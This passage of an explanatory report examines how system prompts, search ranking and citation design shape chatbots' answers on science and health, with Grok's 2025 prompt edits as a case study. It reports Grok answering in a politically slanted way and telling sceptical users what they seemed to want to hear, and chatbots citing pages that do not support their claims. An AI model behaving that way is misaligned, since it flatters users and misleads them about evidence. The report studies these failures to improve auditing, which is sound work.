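| None of xAI's public instructions ("Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses) | | Much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini |

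On 15 July xAI restored an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect claims.

xAI's changes to the prompt moved some answers left and others right. By 11 July, the answers to about a third of the questions had moved left, according to a passage of the Times article quoted by FlowingData. Those answers were mostly about social issues such as abortion and discrimination, while the answers that moved right were mainly about government and the economy.

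The counts alone are weak evidence of an overall move to the right. "More than half" of 41 questions is at least 21, and a third is about 14. If 35 answers had each moved left or right at random, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 14 would occur about 30% of the time. But the Times analysed thousands of responses, enough to repeat each question many times and average out much of the chance variation. The difference between economic and social questions, and the abrupt reversals when xAI edited the prompt, also look very unlikely to be due to chance.

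The version without instructions matters most for finding the cause. Grok's answers became more neutral when the prompt was removed, whereas a slant produced by training would have remained, so the instructions must have supplied much of the difference. That version may still have included a little instruction from xAI, however. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists, among the files xAI had published by November 2025, text that the company inserts before requests to Grok's API. Such text would not spoil a comparison between two archived prompts if it was the same for both.

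The replay shows that an owner can change the substance of a model's answers within days, without retraining it, by editing a few sentences. It doesn't show how far such edits can move answers about well-established science, because the questions were political. But the question about violence has a factual part, which illustrates how a prompt could mislead on a scientific topic. In June Grok told a user that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support. Its July answer was about the number of incidents. A careful answer would report both measures, but an instruction that favours one political direction may lead a model to report only the measure that supports it. A chatbot could mislead about climate change in the same way, by reporting only the number of hurricanes or only their strength.

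The replay also doesn't explain Grok's answers to Dessler. The word "urgent" includes a value judgement, so answers to that question may be easier to shift than answers about the cause of the warming.

### Grok by late 2026

Later evidence about Grok's science answers is mixed. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, who had watched X users ask Grok to settle arguments, wrote in November 2025 that even Grok was "surprisingly consistent" at giving accurate answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution (Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines*). A month later the campaign group Global Witness reported that Grok gave climate denial and conspiracy claims to a user persona that seemed to distrust science, according to The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025). Both findings could be right, since Grok may answer plain questions accurately but still tell users what their earlier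 messages suggest they want to hear. ChatGPT's answers also varied with the persona, so xAI's instructions don't fully explain the problem.

xAI has since replaced the models as well as the prompts. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) put the same conversations about abortion to Grok 3 in February 2026 and to Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question and the first message that pressed for one. Grok 4.3 answered conservatives more often. In a separate test, its answers about guns mirrored the views on abortion that a user had expressed, which happened with no other chatbot in the study. The prompt, the training or both may have changed between the releases.

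Outsiders' access to system prompts has also become less clear. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute credited xAI and Anthropic with publishing system prompts, and found no such transparency for ChatGPT, Gemini or Meta's Llama. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major lab that published the prompts for its chat products, but SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* still listed xAI's collection of prompts in May. The collection may have been out of date, which would make both statements roughly right. Anyone replaying a recent Grok prompt would first have to check that it is the one in use.

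### Three instructions for one climate question

Many owners and deployers would endorse xAI's stated aims for Grok, political neutrality and truth-seeking, but a model needs more specific guidance. The wording of that guidance matters a lot for a question about hurricanes, for example, because the evidence is strong on some parts and weak on others. In its 2021 report, the IPCC concluded with high confidence that human-caused warming increases the heavy rain that tropical cyclones bring. It also concluded that the share of very strong storms had likely grown over four decades, but it had low confidence in any long-term trend in the total number of storms.

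Suppose a user asks, "Is climate change making hurricanes worse?" The answers below are invented to illustrate three instructions:

| Instruction | Possible answer | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Be neutral." | "Climate change may influence hurricanes in several ways, and research continues." | Vagueness, even where the evidence is strong |
| "Present all sides." | "Many scientists link warming to stronger storms. Others point out that hurricanes have always varied naturally." | False balance |
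| "Weight views by the evidence and state the uncertainty." | "In some respects, yes. Warming makes their rain heavier, and a larger share of storms are probably very strong. There is no clear long-term trend in the total number." | Length, and mistakes about how strong the evidence is |

The instruction "be neutral" leaves the meaning of neutrality up to the model. Experts who tried to define it for *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) produced a flowchart. A grader first classifies the request, for example as a factual question, a "should" question or a question with a false premise, and then applies the standard for that type. The standards treat false equivalence between strong and weak evidence as a fault. Two words in a system prompt can't convey all that. If a model has learned to associate neutrality with avoiding conclusions, it will avoid them on factual questions too.

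"Present all sides" is clearer but worse for science, because almost any finding has someone who rejects it. In its July 2025 prompt, xAI told its chatbot to find sources representing "all parties" when a controversial question needed a search. That is good advice for a dispute over a new motorway, but the parties to a dispute about hurricanes might include a coal company, whose interest in the answer doesn't make it a source of evidence. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) sorted people's reasons for disliking chatbots' political answers into categories that include both one-sidedness and false balance. An owner that responds to every complaint about one-sidedness by adding another side will start to receive complaints about false balance.

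A more careful wording can still be ambiguous. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) tests an instruction for chatbots whose search results may favour one side. The model is told not to accept a conclusion just because a document is longer or more forceful, and to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. "Equally" could mean applying the same standards to both sides, as a scientist would. It could also mean giving both sides the same weight in the answer, which creates false balance when one side's best evidence is poor. "Apply the same standards to each side's evidence" would remove the ambiguity.

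An owner can reduce the risks of the third instruction by making it more specific:

"On factual questions, give the best-supported answer first and state how strong the evidence is. Point out what researchers have not settled or studied. Include a minority view if the user asks about it or specialists still debate it, and state how much support it has. On questions of value, describe the main positions without choosing one."

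This version depends on the model's knowledge being accurate. If a model has wrongly learned that warming has clearly increased the number of hurricanes, it may follow the instruction perfectly and still state that conclusion with high confidence.

### What tests of wording have found

The strongest evidence that a sentence can improve accuracy comes from medicine. In 2025 researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, gave six models 300 short patient descriptions, each containing one invented detail, such as a disease or blood test that doesn't exist. Models often accepted the detail and elaborated on it. Girish Nadkarni, the senior researcher, said that a single misleading phrase could prompt a "confident yet entirely wrong answer", according to *AI Chatbots Easily Misled By Fake Medical Info*. *AI chatbots can run with medical misinformation* (2025) describes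 how a built-in warning about false information reduced the risk. The average error rate fell from 66% to 44%, according to the study's results in *Communications Medicine*.

That is a large gain for one added instruction, but the models still made the error in more than 40% of cases. By contrast, Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy made most models' summaries broader. The results may differ because the Mount Sinai warning was about a specific fault, an invented detail in the input, while the request in the summary study was general. But the two studies also used different tasks and models.

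An instruction can also change how often a model does something without making it more accurate about when to do it. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compared 72 system prompts with no prompt, covering eight kinds of instruction at three levels of clarity, with three wordings each. *Response bias* is a model's overall tendency to respond in a certain way, such as by refusing. *Discriminability* is how well it separates the cases that call for that response from those that don't. The study was about safety, but the distinction also applies to answers about science.

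Suppose a chatbot hedges on 10 of 100 settled scientific questions and on 60 of 100 open ones, and its owner adds "express uncertainty" to the system prompt. If the model gets no better at telling the two kinds apart, the figures might rise to 32 and 85. The number of questions it handles properly, by hedging on open questions but not on settled ones, would rise only from 150 (90 + 60) to 153 (68 + 85). An owner that tested only open questions would see a 25-point improvement and miss the needless hedging on 22 more settled questions.

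The effect of tone is harder to isolate. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes, as its title indicates, that empathy itself makes answers less factual. It used system prompts at four levels of warmth, from a ban on pleasantries to "deeply compassionate". The first three include a request for accurate answers, but the warmest doesn't mention accuracy and makes emotional connection the highest priority. If answers got worse under that prompt, either the warmth or the missing request could be the cause. A deployer that wants a friendly chatbot should at least keep the request for accuracy.

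None of these experiments compares the instructions "be neutral", "present all sides" and "weight by evidence" on the same scientific questions. The comparison would be cheap to run through an API, and an owner should run it on its own model, because the best wording for one model may not be the best for another.

### Instructions from deployers

Most deployers' instructions are harmless, such as a pharmacy's rule to answer in two paragraphs and refer urgent symptoms to a doctor. But deployers' instructions rank above users', and deployers can abuse this. In 2025, researchers found that added instructions could make some commercial models give false health answers, while others were more resistant. A 2026 study by Modi and colleagues found that safeguards against health disinformation still differed greatly among six public chatbots.

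Commercial instructions can bias answers without making any sentence false. A supplement shop might tell its chatbot to be positive about its products. Trials have found that taking vitamin C regularly doesn't prevent colds in most people, though it shortens them slightly. If a customer asks whether vitamin C prevents colds, the chatbot might reply, "Vitamin C supports your immune system and can shorten a cold." Both claims are true, but they would leave the customer thinking that vitamin C prevents colds. The shop could avoid this by instructing the chatbot to answer questions about evidence before mentioning products.

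An owner's updates can also change how a deployer's prompt works. A deployer that uses a dated snapshot of the model can test each new version before switching to it, although some of the instructions that the owner adds may still change.

### Changing a prompt safely

Before editing a system prompt, the owner or deployer needs a fixed test set. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* is a good model for scientific topics. It tests whether the chatbot states the consensus and corrects myths, using five wordings of each item and varying the user's scepticism. It analyses questions of value separately. An owner should add open scientific questions, on which the chatbot should express uncertainty, and subjects that the edit isn't supposed to affect. The set should also include messy conversations. The lines that xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour in July 2025 might well have passed a test made of single,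 polite questions, because the problems arose in threads where users had already posted extreme views.

An owner can check whether the test detects bad prompts by comparing scores under the original prompt with scores under a deliberately bad edit, such as "treat every scientific question as an open debate". If the scores hardly change, the test set needs better questions. *Don't Change My View* (2025), which presents a method for auditing ideological bias, makes a similar comparison between Grok 4 under its original system prompt and Grok 4 under a version edited to reflect a conservative Christian worldview.

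The next step is to run the old and new prompts on the same model and compare the answers question by question, without letting the graders know which prompt produced which answer. Suppose there are 400 questions, and the chatbot answers 360 correctly under the old prompt and 350 under the new one. The difference is 2.5 percentage points. Treated as two separate samples, these scores have a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so the loss could easily be chance. But suppose that only 18 answers changed between right and wrong, and 14 of those got worse. If the edit made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least that uneven would be

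2 × (3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1)/2¹⁸ ≈ 0.03

where the numbers in brackets count the ways in which 14, 15, 16, 17 or all 18 changes could be for the worse. That is fairly good evidence of harm. Running the old prompt twice would also show how many answers change when nobody has edited anything.

The test has to use the full text that reaches the model, including anything the software adds. xAI's July failure came from old instructions that an update inserted, so a test of the intended prompt alone would have missed them. A second person should therefore approve changes to the code that assembles the prompt, as well as edits to the prompt itself. The software should block publication of any change without this approval, because the employee who edited Grok's prompt in May 2025 got around an existing review process.

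A staged release can catch faults too rare to show up in the test set. The owner first uses the new prompt for a small share of users and monitors their conversations. If a serious fault occurs in one conversation in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 30,000 conversations is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%, provided the monitoring recognises it. The owner should decide beforehand which results will stop the release, and keep the old prompt ready to restore.

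Finally, the owner should publish each version with its date, the reason for the change, and the scores before and after it. Willison suggested that xAI's public collection update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, because manual updates had missed the lines that caused the trouble in July. An automatic log would also let outsiders test an edit the same day, instead of reconstructing it two months later as the Times had to.

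## Choosing where the chatbot searches and what it cites

Telling a model to weight views by the evidence helps only if the model has good evidence. When a chatbot searches the web, its owner's software picks a few pages from billions and passes parts of them to the model. The answer usually includes *citations*, which are links or references meant to show where its statements came from. An owner can alter answers a great deal at this stage without changing the model or its system prompt.

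### From a question to a list of links

Take the question "Are stem cells good for autism?" Some clinics sell stem-cell treatments for autism, although researchers have not shown that they work.

The chatbot first has to determine whether to search. Owners typically train the model to request a search when a question seems to need one, or use a separate program to identify those questions. Google similarly chooses when to show AI Overviews, the summaries that its Gemini model writes above ordinary search results, and does not publish its criteria. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches and got a summary for 64.7% of those phrased as questions, but only 9.5% of the rest. A chatbot will give out-of-date answers from its training data if it searches too rarely, and may replace a correct answer with a worse one from a web page if it searches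 too often.

Next, a model rewrites the question as one or more search queries. "Stem cell therapy autism success stories" will bring up clinics, while "stem cells autism randomised trial" will bring up research. The owner influences the wording through training and instructions. Queries usually go wrong by keeping the user's assumption. Running several different queries reduces the damage from a bad one, and Google does this for some AI Overviews, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

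The queries go to an *index*, a stored and searchable copy of many pages. An owner can build its own, pay for access to another company's, or add a specialised one such as PubMed, the US government's catalogue of medical papers. A page missing from the index can't influence the answer, however good it is.

Ranking software then scores the pages, typically by how closely each one matches the query, how many other sites link to it and how recent it is. None of these measures whether the page is correct. A clinic's page with the heading "Are stem cells good for autism?" may match a user's question more closely than a careful review with a technical title.

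The owner can adjust this ranking by favouring some sites and demoting or blocking others. It might favour universities, for example, and block companies that sell the treatment the user is asking about. Rules strict enough to keep out advertising can also exclude good pages.

Since pages are long, the software usually cuts them into passages and gives the model only the best matches. The owner sets how long the passages are and how many the model gets. If the passages are too short, the model may get a sentence reporting that children improved after treatment, but not the later one explaining that the trial had no comparison group.

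The model then writes its answer using the passages and what it learned in training. An owner can tell it to use only the passages, which prevents some made-up claims but makes the model more likely to repeat errors from a bad page. Without that restriction, the model may add claims that none of the pages contain.

Finally, the chatbot attaches citations. The model can insert them as it writes, or a separate program can search afterwards for pages that match each finished sentence. The second method can easily find a page on the right subject that doesn't contain the claim.

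Small failure rates add up over the eight steps. If each step goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all eight go right for only about 66% of questions (0.95⁸). The real figure may be higher, because a model can sometimes recognise a sales page and ignore it.

### Links to private clinics

Jeremy Snyder and colleagues tested six chatbots on questions about stem cells for autism, Alzheimer's disease and cerebral palsy. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that their 540 queries from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto returned 5,025 links. Research institutions accounted for 49.1% of the links, for-profit businesses selling treatments for 23.4%, and government and other public institutions for 3.7%.

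| Chatbot | Share of links that led to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

All six companies could draw on the same web, so the differences must come largely from how they designed their search systems. The study can't show which step in those systems was responsible. For example, Meta might use an index with more clinic websites, or Anthropic might rank commercial sites lower.

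About 200 of the commercial links led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that none of the questions had asked about. The researchers believe that these clinics published pages about stem cells only to appear in related searches. If they are right, the software ranked pages highly because they matched the question, even though their authors had no expertise in the subject.

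The study counted links but did not score the answers. A chatbot can cite a clinic while warning people about it, or cite excellent research and still be wrong. Grok had the fewest commercial links here, but an earlier version gave the largest number of highly problematic answers in the *BMJ Open* audit. Still, a chatbot that links to a clinic's booking page in an answer about autism can send parents to a company with a financial interest in the answer.

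### Which studies a chatbot finds

Two measures show how well a chatbot's citations match a list made by experts. *Precision* is the share of its citations that are on the list, and *recall* is the share of the list that it cites. Suppose experts identify 20 relevant studies, and a chatbot cites 10 studies, of which 6 are on the list:

precision = 6/10 = 60%

recall = 6/20 = 30%

The chatbot missed 14 of the 20 studies on the experts' list. The four studies it cited that were not on the list might be irrelevant, or they might be good studies that appeared after the experts finished. Because the chatbot cited only 10 studies, its recall could not have exceeded 50%, even if all 10 had been on the list.

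Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, tested three chatbots against the study lists from 20 new reviews by Cochrane, an organisation whose reviewers try to find every relevant study on a medical question. They asked the chatbots about the same topics, told them to cite individual studies rather than reviews, and collected 720 answers in July 2026. On average, the chatbots cited 39.2% of the listed studies.

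| Chatbot | Studies cited per answer | Precision | Recall | Overlap between repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 15.8 | 65% | 63% | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.3 | 52% | 37% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 69% | 17% | 0.56 |

The overlap between two answers is the number of Cochrane's studies that both cited, divided by the number that at least one cited. Gemini's overlap was 0.56, so it often cited noticeably different studies when someone asked the same question again.

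Gemini had the best precision and the worst recall, mainly because it cited so few studies. Cochrane's lists averaged 22 studies, so an answer that cites four can't cover most of them. Google could probably raise Gemini's recall just by letting it cite more studies, although precision might fall. Together, the answers included 74.2% of Cochrane's studies, which suggests that the chatbots could find many of the studies missing from any one answer.

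The researchers also kept the request the same but varied whether the user introduced themselves as a patient, a clinician or a researcher who compiles reviews. Recall was 36.1% for the patient, 38.6% for the clinician and 42.8% for the researcher. The gap is modest, but it disadvantages the patient, who is least likely to notice a missing study. An owner could narrow it by removing personal details from the search queries unless they affect which evidence is relevant, as age or pregnancy would.

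Larger studies were much more likely to appear. Each doubling of the number of participants multiplied a study's odds of appearing by 1.5, after the researchers accounted for its age, its citation rate and whether it was free to read. If a trial of 100 people had a 50% chance of appearing, a similar trial of 200 would have a 60% chance and one of 800 a 77% chance. Large trials may rank higher in searches or appear more often in training data, or the model may give them more weight as evidence. Liu and colleagues could not tell which of these explained the result.

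This preference for large trials can make an answer more accurate, because small trials give less precise results and journals are more likely to publish the ones with striking findings. But small trials may be the only evidence available on a rare disease or on a group such as young children.

Precision and recall also don't measure what the studies found. In the example above, suppose that 14 of the experts' 20 studies found no benefit from a treatment and 6 found some benefit. A chatbot that cited only the 6 positive studies would have the same precision and recall as one that cited a representative 6. An auditor should therefore compare the results of the cited studies with those of the full list.

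A chatbot can have low recall and still give a good answer. One good Cochrane review would serve most patients better than 20 separate trials, but the chatbots in the test were told not to use reviews. An owner that wants to give the public accurate answers should favour recent systematic reviews in its ranking, and turn to individual studies when no review exists or new trials have appeared since.

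### Chatbots compared with search engines

Even an incomplete chatbot could be better than a page of search results, which is the alternative for most people. In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR tested this with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, using foreign propaganda rather than science. The researchers took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, and the other assumed that the story was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" when Russia had shelled it.

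*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots failed to challenge a story at all in 12 of 180 answers (6.7%), while four search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages (15%). The gap is 8.3 percentage points, with a simple margin of error of about 7.4 points, but the true margin is wider because all the questions came from the same 15 stories.

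NPR's scoring was generous to search engines. A results page failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood uncritically, so a page with several false articles and one fact-check passed, even though a hurried user might open only the top link. However, one of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex, which may have done unusually badly on Russian propaganda.

On average, AI summaries in search results did worse than both chatbots and ordinary links, but Google's and Microsoft's summaries differed greatly. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and mostly debunked the stories. Microsoft's Bing produced summaries for fewer than half the questions, and most of those failed. Google objected that the questions were rare and did not represent normal use. After NPR showed Microsoft the failures, Bing no longer produced summaries for those questions. This was a quick fix, but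 other wordings of the questions remain untested.

Chatbots' accuracy seems to depend heavily on the supply of good pages. Abu-Fadel describes research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93% of false stories that at least one certified fact-checker had covered, compared with 76% of the others. If science questions follow the same pattern, chatbots should do well on vaccines and autism, where there are many good pages, and worse on a new stem-cell treatment that only its sellers have written about. NPR found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. Bad sources may have caused the errors, but harder questions could also explain both the errors and the use of those sources.

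### When a real citation doesn't support the sentence

Invented references, once the best-known fault of chatbots, have become rare in answers that use search. Liu and colleagues matched 7,676 citations to real publications and found 23 that matched none, all from Claude. Of the matched citations, 3.0% had a mistake such as the wrong author or year. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found broken and irrelevant links, but no invented sources, in answers from four chatbots.

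A more common fault is citing a real page that doesn't support the claim, which a checker will miss if they only confirm that the page exists. The page may cover the same subject without making the claim, or it may make a weaker one. Suppose a chatbot answers, "Stem cells improve speech in autistic children," and cites a real trial in which 25 children spoke better after treatment. If the trial had no comparison group, it can't show that the treatment caused the improvement, because the children might have improved anyway as they grew older.

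A chatbot's source can also be a fake version of a real one. When asked about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed illegally in France, Meta AI attributed it to the magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never published the story, which came from a video that imitated it. Meta AI didn't say until the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation.

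Xu and colleagues measured how often citations fail. They broke Google's AI Overviews into 98,020 separate claims and had a language model compare each one with the pages cited:

| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Supported by the cited pages | 89.0% |
| Not mentioned in any cited page | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

Some of the unsupported claims may have come from social media pages and videos that the researchers did not read. Even if all of those claims were sound, about 5% would remain unsupported.

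*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports a far worse result from 3,611 health questions in September 2026. It estimates that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements, 20.8% made factual claims with no citation. In one case, an overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which none of the cited pages advised.

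The subject alone can't explain the difference between the two studies, because Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims. Agnoli and colleagues used longer, more complicated questions and a stricter program to check the statements. In a sample of 100 statements, people judged 67 to be supported and the program judged 54, so the researchers adjusted their estimate upwards. An owner that reports a support rate should therefore publish its questions and have people check a sample of the program's verdicts.

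Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews against checklists written by doctors, and found almost no relationship between accuracy and how well the citations supported the statements. Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, compared with 39.2% for those with citations. The researchers suggest that Gemini may answer mostly from its training, that Google may attach citations after the answer is complete, or that the web pages may be out of date. Comparing the same model's answers with and without search would help separate these explanations.

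Good sources don't guarantee good advice either. When critics challenged an overview about diet and pancreatic cancer, Google replied that the overview accurately cited reputable sources such as Johns Hopkins University, according to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*. But Google also called the effect of fatty foods "nuanced", which partly conceded that a reputable page can still be the wrong one for a particular patient.

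Mike Caulfield, who studies digital literacy at the University of Washington Bothell, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better response when users ask them to re-examine the evidence and summarise it. Unlike "Are you sure?", such a request directs the model back to the evidence.

### Grokipedia

Some sources, such as xAI's Wikipedia rival Grokipedia, are a risk because of who controls them. AI systems write and edit all of Grokipedia, with no direct human editing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk’s Grokipedia in Factual Answers*. A chatbot company that also builds an encyclopedia can influence the answers of competitors' chatbots that search it.

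Many of Grokipedia's articles are close copies of Wikipedia's. PolitiFact found that its article about Monday was a 96% match but omitted Wikipedia's 22 references. Other articles differ more. Heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports a claim in Grokipedia that pornography contributed to the AIDS crisis. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* recounts that researchers at Cornell Tech found 34 citations in Grokipedia to the conspiracy site InfoWars and 42 to the white nationalist forum Stormfront. Those are few citations for an encyclopedia with at least 95,000 articles, but Wikipedia did not cite InfoWars at all.

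In early 2026 The Guardian asked ChatGPT just over a dozen questions and found nine citations of Grokipedia in the answers. Storyboard18 reported that the marketing company Ahrefs found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9%. ChatGPT cited English Wikipedia about 11 times as often. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* quotes a Verge article in which an analyst said that Google's AI tools also cited Grokipedia, but usually as one of several sources, while ChatGPT often put it among the first.

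These counts don't measure how many answers were wrong. Most of the citations were for obscure or uncontroversial questions, and Grokipedia may well have had those facts right. But on obscure questions, chatbots have few other pages to cite and users are least able to spot a mistake.

If a chatbot finds the same statement in Wikipedia and Grokipedia, it may treat them as two sources that agree, even when one article was copied from the other. An owner can reduce this error by having its software detect near-identical text and count it once, but reworded copies are harder to detect.

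### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

Owners usually treat government health agencies as safe sources. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) rewrote its page on autism and vaccines. The agency called the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", arguing that studies had not ruled out the possibility. Large studies have repeatedly found no link. No study can rule out every conceivable effect, so the CDC's argument would apply equally to almost any statement that something is harmless.

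The health department told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that it was updating the site to reflect "gold standard, evidence-based science". Alison Singer of the Autism Science Foundation replied that researchers had studied vaccines more thoroughly than any other environmental factor as a possible cause of autism, according to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*.

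The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", but added an asterisk. It explained in a footnote that the heading remained because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate's health committee, as NPR's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025) reports. If a chatbot's software selected a passage from the new text, the model might report doubt that the evidence doesn't justify. If it selected only the heading, the model would give the right answer but cite a page that now includes arguments against it.

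Researchers do not appear to have published a comparison of chatbots' answers before and after the change. The high vaccine scores that Siebielec and Raciborski reported four months after it are reassuring, but without a matching test from October 2025 they can't show whether the CDC's page had any effect. For *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, the doctor Céline Gounder put 37 questions to the US government's chatbot, which got some right and some wrong. Without an earlier test for comparison, those results can't show the page's effect either.

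A simple controlled test could measure how much a model relies on a page it has been given. A tester could ask the model "Do vaccines cause autism?" 200 times through an API, supplying an archived copy of the old CDC page half the time and the new page the other half, and compare the answers. Repeating the test with two or three other agencies' pages alongside would show whether the model avoids the new page's error when it has other sources.

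### Retracted papers and invented diseases

When a journal retracts a paper, the paper usually stays online with a notice attached. Copies on other sites may lack the notice, and so may the passage that the search software selects. In 2025 Mike Thelwall and colleagues reported that they had asked a ChatGPT model 30 times to assess each of 217 papers that journals had retracted or researchers had seriously questioned. None of the 6,510 responses mentioned the retractions or concerns.

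The test by Liu and colleagues suggests that newer chatbots with search rarely rely on retracted trials, though it wasn't designed to measure this. The chatbots cited 143 studies that Cochrane's reviewers had rejected. The reviewers had rejected eight of these because of their publication status, a category that includes retracted trials, duplicates and plans for trials, so at most eight were known to be retracted. An owner can catch most retracted papers by checking each paper's identifier against a public database of retractions before giving the paper to the model.

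An invented disease is harder to catch because there is nothing to retract. In 2024 the Swedish researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström made up an eye condition called bixonimania and posted fake papers about it online. Several chatbots then described it to users as real. Ranking software is poorly suited to preventing this because only the inventor's pages mention an invented word, so they rank first however weak they are. The chatbot could check unfamiliar names against the World Health Organization's list of diseases. If it found no match, it could reply, "I can find only a few papers that mention this condition, and no medical authority that recognises it."

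### A list of trusted sites, or open ranking?

An owner can restrict searches on scientific questions to a fixed list of trusted sites, or let the ranking software choose from the whole web. A list is easy to explain and check. It would have removed nearly all the clinics from the stem-cell answers, as well as Grokipedia and the fake papers on bixonimania. A list of a few dozen sites is probably the better choice for a deployer such as the pharmacy, which answers a narrow range of questions and may be liable for mistakes.

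The main weakness of a list of approved sites, as the CDC's page shows, is that whoever controls a site can change it after it is approved. A list also leaves out good pages that nobody thought to add. Caulfield told NPR about a false story whose only correction was in Turkish. A chatbot found the correction, but a list of English-language agencies would have excluded it. Whoever writes the list also settles some disputes in advance, which matters for questions such as the origin of COVID-19, where official bodies were too confident at first.

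Open ranking finds more sources, but it is easier for sellers and propagandists to manipulate. Like any ranking, it also favors some sites over others. Xu and colleagues found that 14.2% of the links in Google's AI Overviews led to social media and similar sites, compared with 49.9% of the links on the first page of ordinary results. Google evidently applies different preferences to its summaries and has not published them.

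With those preferences, the overviews avoid the worst pages on the first page of search results but don't match the best ones. Xu and colleagues found that the overviews cited sites that were more credible than those on the first page as a whole. That advantage disappeared when they compared the overviews with only the top five results, and the top three were slightly more credible than the overviews' sources. Agnoli and colleagues, who also used only the top five results, found that the overviews cited more commercial publishers, such as WebMD, and did slightly worse on four of six measures of quality.

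Agnoli and colleagues sensibly recommend that Google favour academic and government sites, but their own figures suggest this would not improve accuracy much, since better sources can do little for a model that doesn't use them properly. Two measures of source quality had correlations of 0.10 and −0.05 with the doctors' scores for accuracy and completeness, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

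For a general chatbot, the best design is probably open ranking with a strong preference for systematic reviews and for health and science agencies from several countries. The owner should prevent the chatbot from using a seller's site as evidence that a treatment works, though the chatbot can still cite the site for a price or an address. On important questions, the owner can also require several agencies to agree. For example, if the software checks five agencies' pages on vaccines and autism and the chatbot reports a shared position only when at least four agree, one rewritten page can't reverse the answer. The software should save dated copies of those pages and alert a person when one changes, because the change could be a political edit or an urgent safety warning, which require very different responses from the chatbot.

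## Effects on what the public knows and believes

Faults in a chatbot's answers affect public knowledge if many people read the answers, believe them and miss the mistakes. Surveys measure fairly well how many people read the answers. Experiments measure whether people believe them, but mostly within minutes of a conversation with the chatbot, and more often on politics or conspiracy theories than on science.

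### Who asks, and how far they trust the answers

A Pew Research Center survey found that 49% of American adults have used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, 2026, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of adults used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons in June 2026. A quarter of adults used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

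The health research organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. These surveys covered health, so they don't show how many people ask AI about climate or other sciences.

Users find chatbots' answers useful without fully trusting them. In Pew's June survey, 47% of those who used chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, and 48% called it somewhat helpful. But only 18% rated the information extremely or very accurate in an earlier Pew survey, according to Healthcare Dive. Raynes and Maese report in *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* that just 4% of users strongly trusted the accuracy of the information. A quick, free and readable answer can seem helpful even to someone who doubts it.

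Some people act on the answers anyway. Raynes and Maese report that 59% of users research a question before seeing a doctor, and that about 14 million adults have skipped a visit after using AI. Some of those visits were probably unnecessary, but others may have been important.

Most users check some answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 Americans who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 947 said they sometimes checked answers, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did. The most common ways of checking were searching online and looking at the chatbot's sources. People tend to overstate good habits in surveys, and one user said in an interview that they probably wouldn't open a source if they were in a rush.

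### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

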